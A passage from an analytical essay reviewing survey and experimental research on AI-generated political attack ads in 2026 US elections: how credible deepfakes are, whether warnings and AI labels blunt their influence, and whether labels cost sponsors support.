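None of these questions measures whether an AI-edited ad would change anyone's vote. Many voters dislike attack ads of every kind and still vote for the candidates who run them. *Deceptive Uses of Artificial Intelligence in Elections Strengthen Support for AI Ban* (2024), by Andreas Jungherr, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Alexander Wuttke, reports a survey and two experiments with 7,635 Americans in all. People objected most strongly to deceptive uses of AI, but learning about such uses did not substantially lower their opinion of the party responsible. If that held in 2026, a campaign could run an ad that most voters considered wrong and lose very little support.

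Democrats were betting that the AI ad mocking Talarico would backfire. Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, describes his response, an ad in which he walks through a warehouse of television sets playing the Republican attacks. He denies being a member of the Chinese Communist Party, among other things, and says he doesn't need AI because the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough. Talarico's win is consistent with a backlash, but it is weak evidence of one because Democrats did so well that year. He also had to use some of his own airtime to repeat the accusations and deny them, a drawback that vote totals don't measure.

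There is some evidence that audiences prefer ads made by people. Greenwood (2026) reports this finding in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*. But the study was about consumers' preferences, and an attack ad doesn't have to be likable to work.

### Whether people believe realistic fakes

An early experiment suggested that deepfakes leave more people unsure than deceived. In a study published in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. About one in six believed that Obama had said it, while about a third weren't sure. Patricia Murphy's reaction to the Collins video was closer to that of the unsure group, since she couldn't rule out that it was real.

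A later, larger study found that a much higher share of people believed deepfakes. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented 5,750 Americans with invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren. Some saw a deepfake video, while others got the same material as an audio recording or a written headline. Up to half found the deepfakes credible, but the videos were no more credible than the audio or text and didn't make people feel any worse about Warren.

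The gap between one in six and one in two is probably due largely to the material, though the researchers also asked different questions. A former president swearing on camera is harder to believe than an ordinary political scandal. Candidates are therefore probably more vulnerable to ads like the barn dance one, which put Ager in a scene that suited him.

The comparison with text and audio suggests that Republicans might have persuaded about as many people that Ager danced with drag queens by simply saying so. It also supports Sarah Steiner's worry about Blakeman's *South Park* cartoon, because if fake audio is as believable as fake video, a cloned voice may deceive people even when the drawings are crude. However, the researchers collected their data in 2020, and the tools have improved enormously since then. A modern deepfake might be more believable than a headline, even if the older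 ones were not.

A deepfake can also lower people's opinion of its target. In a Dutch experiment published in 2021, Tom Dobber and colleagues showed some of their 278 participants a deepfake in which a Christian Democratic politician joked about the crucifixion. Those who saw it liked the politician less, but their opinion of his party didn't change significantly. The sample was small, and the joke was likely to offend his own voters. Collins's campaign took a similar approach by making a senator from a farming state appear to sneer at farmers.

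All of this evidence concerns fakes that someone could mistake for real. It applies to the Collins video, the barn dance and perhaps the salon pictures of Ossoff, but hardly at all to Blakeman's dunk or Bichler's contorted pose.

### Whether a fake still works when people know it is fake

A scene that nobody believes might still change how people feel about the target, even if Lee and Blakeman were right to assume that it can't mislead anyone.

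Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested whether warnings reduce the influence of deepfakes in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). In three experiments with fewer than 700 participants in total, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some were first warned that the video was fake. The warnings reduced the video's influence, but many people still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who had believed the warning.

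That result suggests that a label doesn't make a realistic fake harmless. It would apply most directly to the labeled Michigan ad that shows Abdul El-Sayed laughing over cards celebrating terrorism, or to the barn dance ad if the committee had labeled it. However, the people in the study's videos weren't politicians, and participants were judging guilt instead of choosing a candidate. Voters who already know and like Ossoff may be harder to influence.

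It is less clear that the result extends to caricature. A confession gives viewers a specific claim to remember, but Bichler's pose doesn't. The pose might still lead a voter who has never met her to think of her as ridiculous. The closest evidence is older and comes from comedy. A 2012 study by Jody Baumgartner, Jonathan Morris and Natasha Walth found that young adults who had seen Tina Fey impersonate Sarah Palin on *Saturday Night Live* in 2008 became more negative about Palin than those who hadn't, even though nobody thought Fey was Palin. But the researchers didn't control who watched the show, and people who chose to watch may have been growing more negative about Palin anyway.

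By contrast, Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne (2007) found that people paid attention to funny messages about social issues but tended to discount them as just jokes. They also found signs that the messages became more persuasive over time, perhaps because people remembered the point but forgot it came from a joke. If political ads work the same way, the yoga ad could have helped Lee little in the week people were laughing at it and a bit more by November.

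An obvious fake can plausibly hurt its target, but there is no good estimate of how much. The effect probably depends on how well voters already know the target. Hochul had been governor for five years, so one more picture of her as a thief was unlikely to change many minds. Bichler was new to most voters, so Lee's caricature had more potential to shape their opinion of her, but she still won.

The narrator's claims in the yoga ad are easier to assess because they don't depend on AI. Emily Thorson (2016) found in experiments that a false accusation continued to lower people's opinion of a candidate even after a correction had convinced them it was false. A voter who read WHQR's article about the Quaker group could therefore accept that Lee's evidence was worthless and still think a little less of Bichler.

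### Whether a label costs the sponsor support

Labels could also hurt the campaign that uses them, which would help explain why most of the ads had none. In 2024, researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed about 1,000 people political ads from fictional candidates, some with labels like those that states require. The labels lowered people's opinion of the candidate who made the ad, especially for attack ads. This would give campaigns a reason to hide their use of AI, since they would avoid that harm unless someone caught them.

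The penalty is probably smaller in real elections. People judging a fictional candidate have only the ad and its label to go on, while a Republican in Wilmington had known of Michael Lee for years. The finding that deceptive uses of AI did little damage to real parties fits this explanation.

Two studies from 2025 tested how AI labels affect the labeled message, and their results differed. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos, Chen Shani, Weiyan Shi and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Labeling the arguments as AI-written did not significantly change that effect, although nearly everyone believed the label.

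*Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, by Chloe Wittenberg, Ziv Epstein, Gabrielle Péloquin-Skulski and colleagues, reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans that tested labels on social media posts containing AI-generated media. Labels that described how the content was made and labels that warned it might mislead both reduced belief in the posts' claims.

The two results are compatible. Learning who wrote a policy argument doesn't make the argument better or worse, but a picture is supposed to be evidence that something happened, and it no longer is once you know a computer made it. By this logic, a label should weaken the barn dance scene more than the narrator's claims in the yoga ad.

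It is unclear whether Lee's label hurt him with voters, because the experiments tested plain, official-sounding notices and his was a joke. Viewers who found it funny may have liked him more for it. Those who already found the ad creepy would probably have held the ad against him even without the label.
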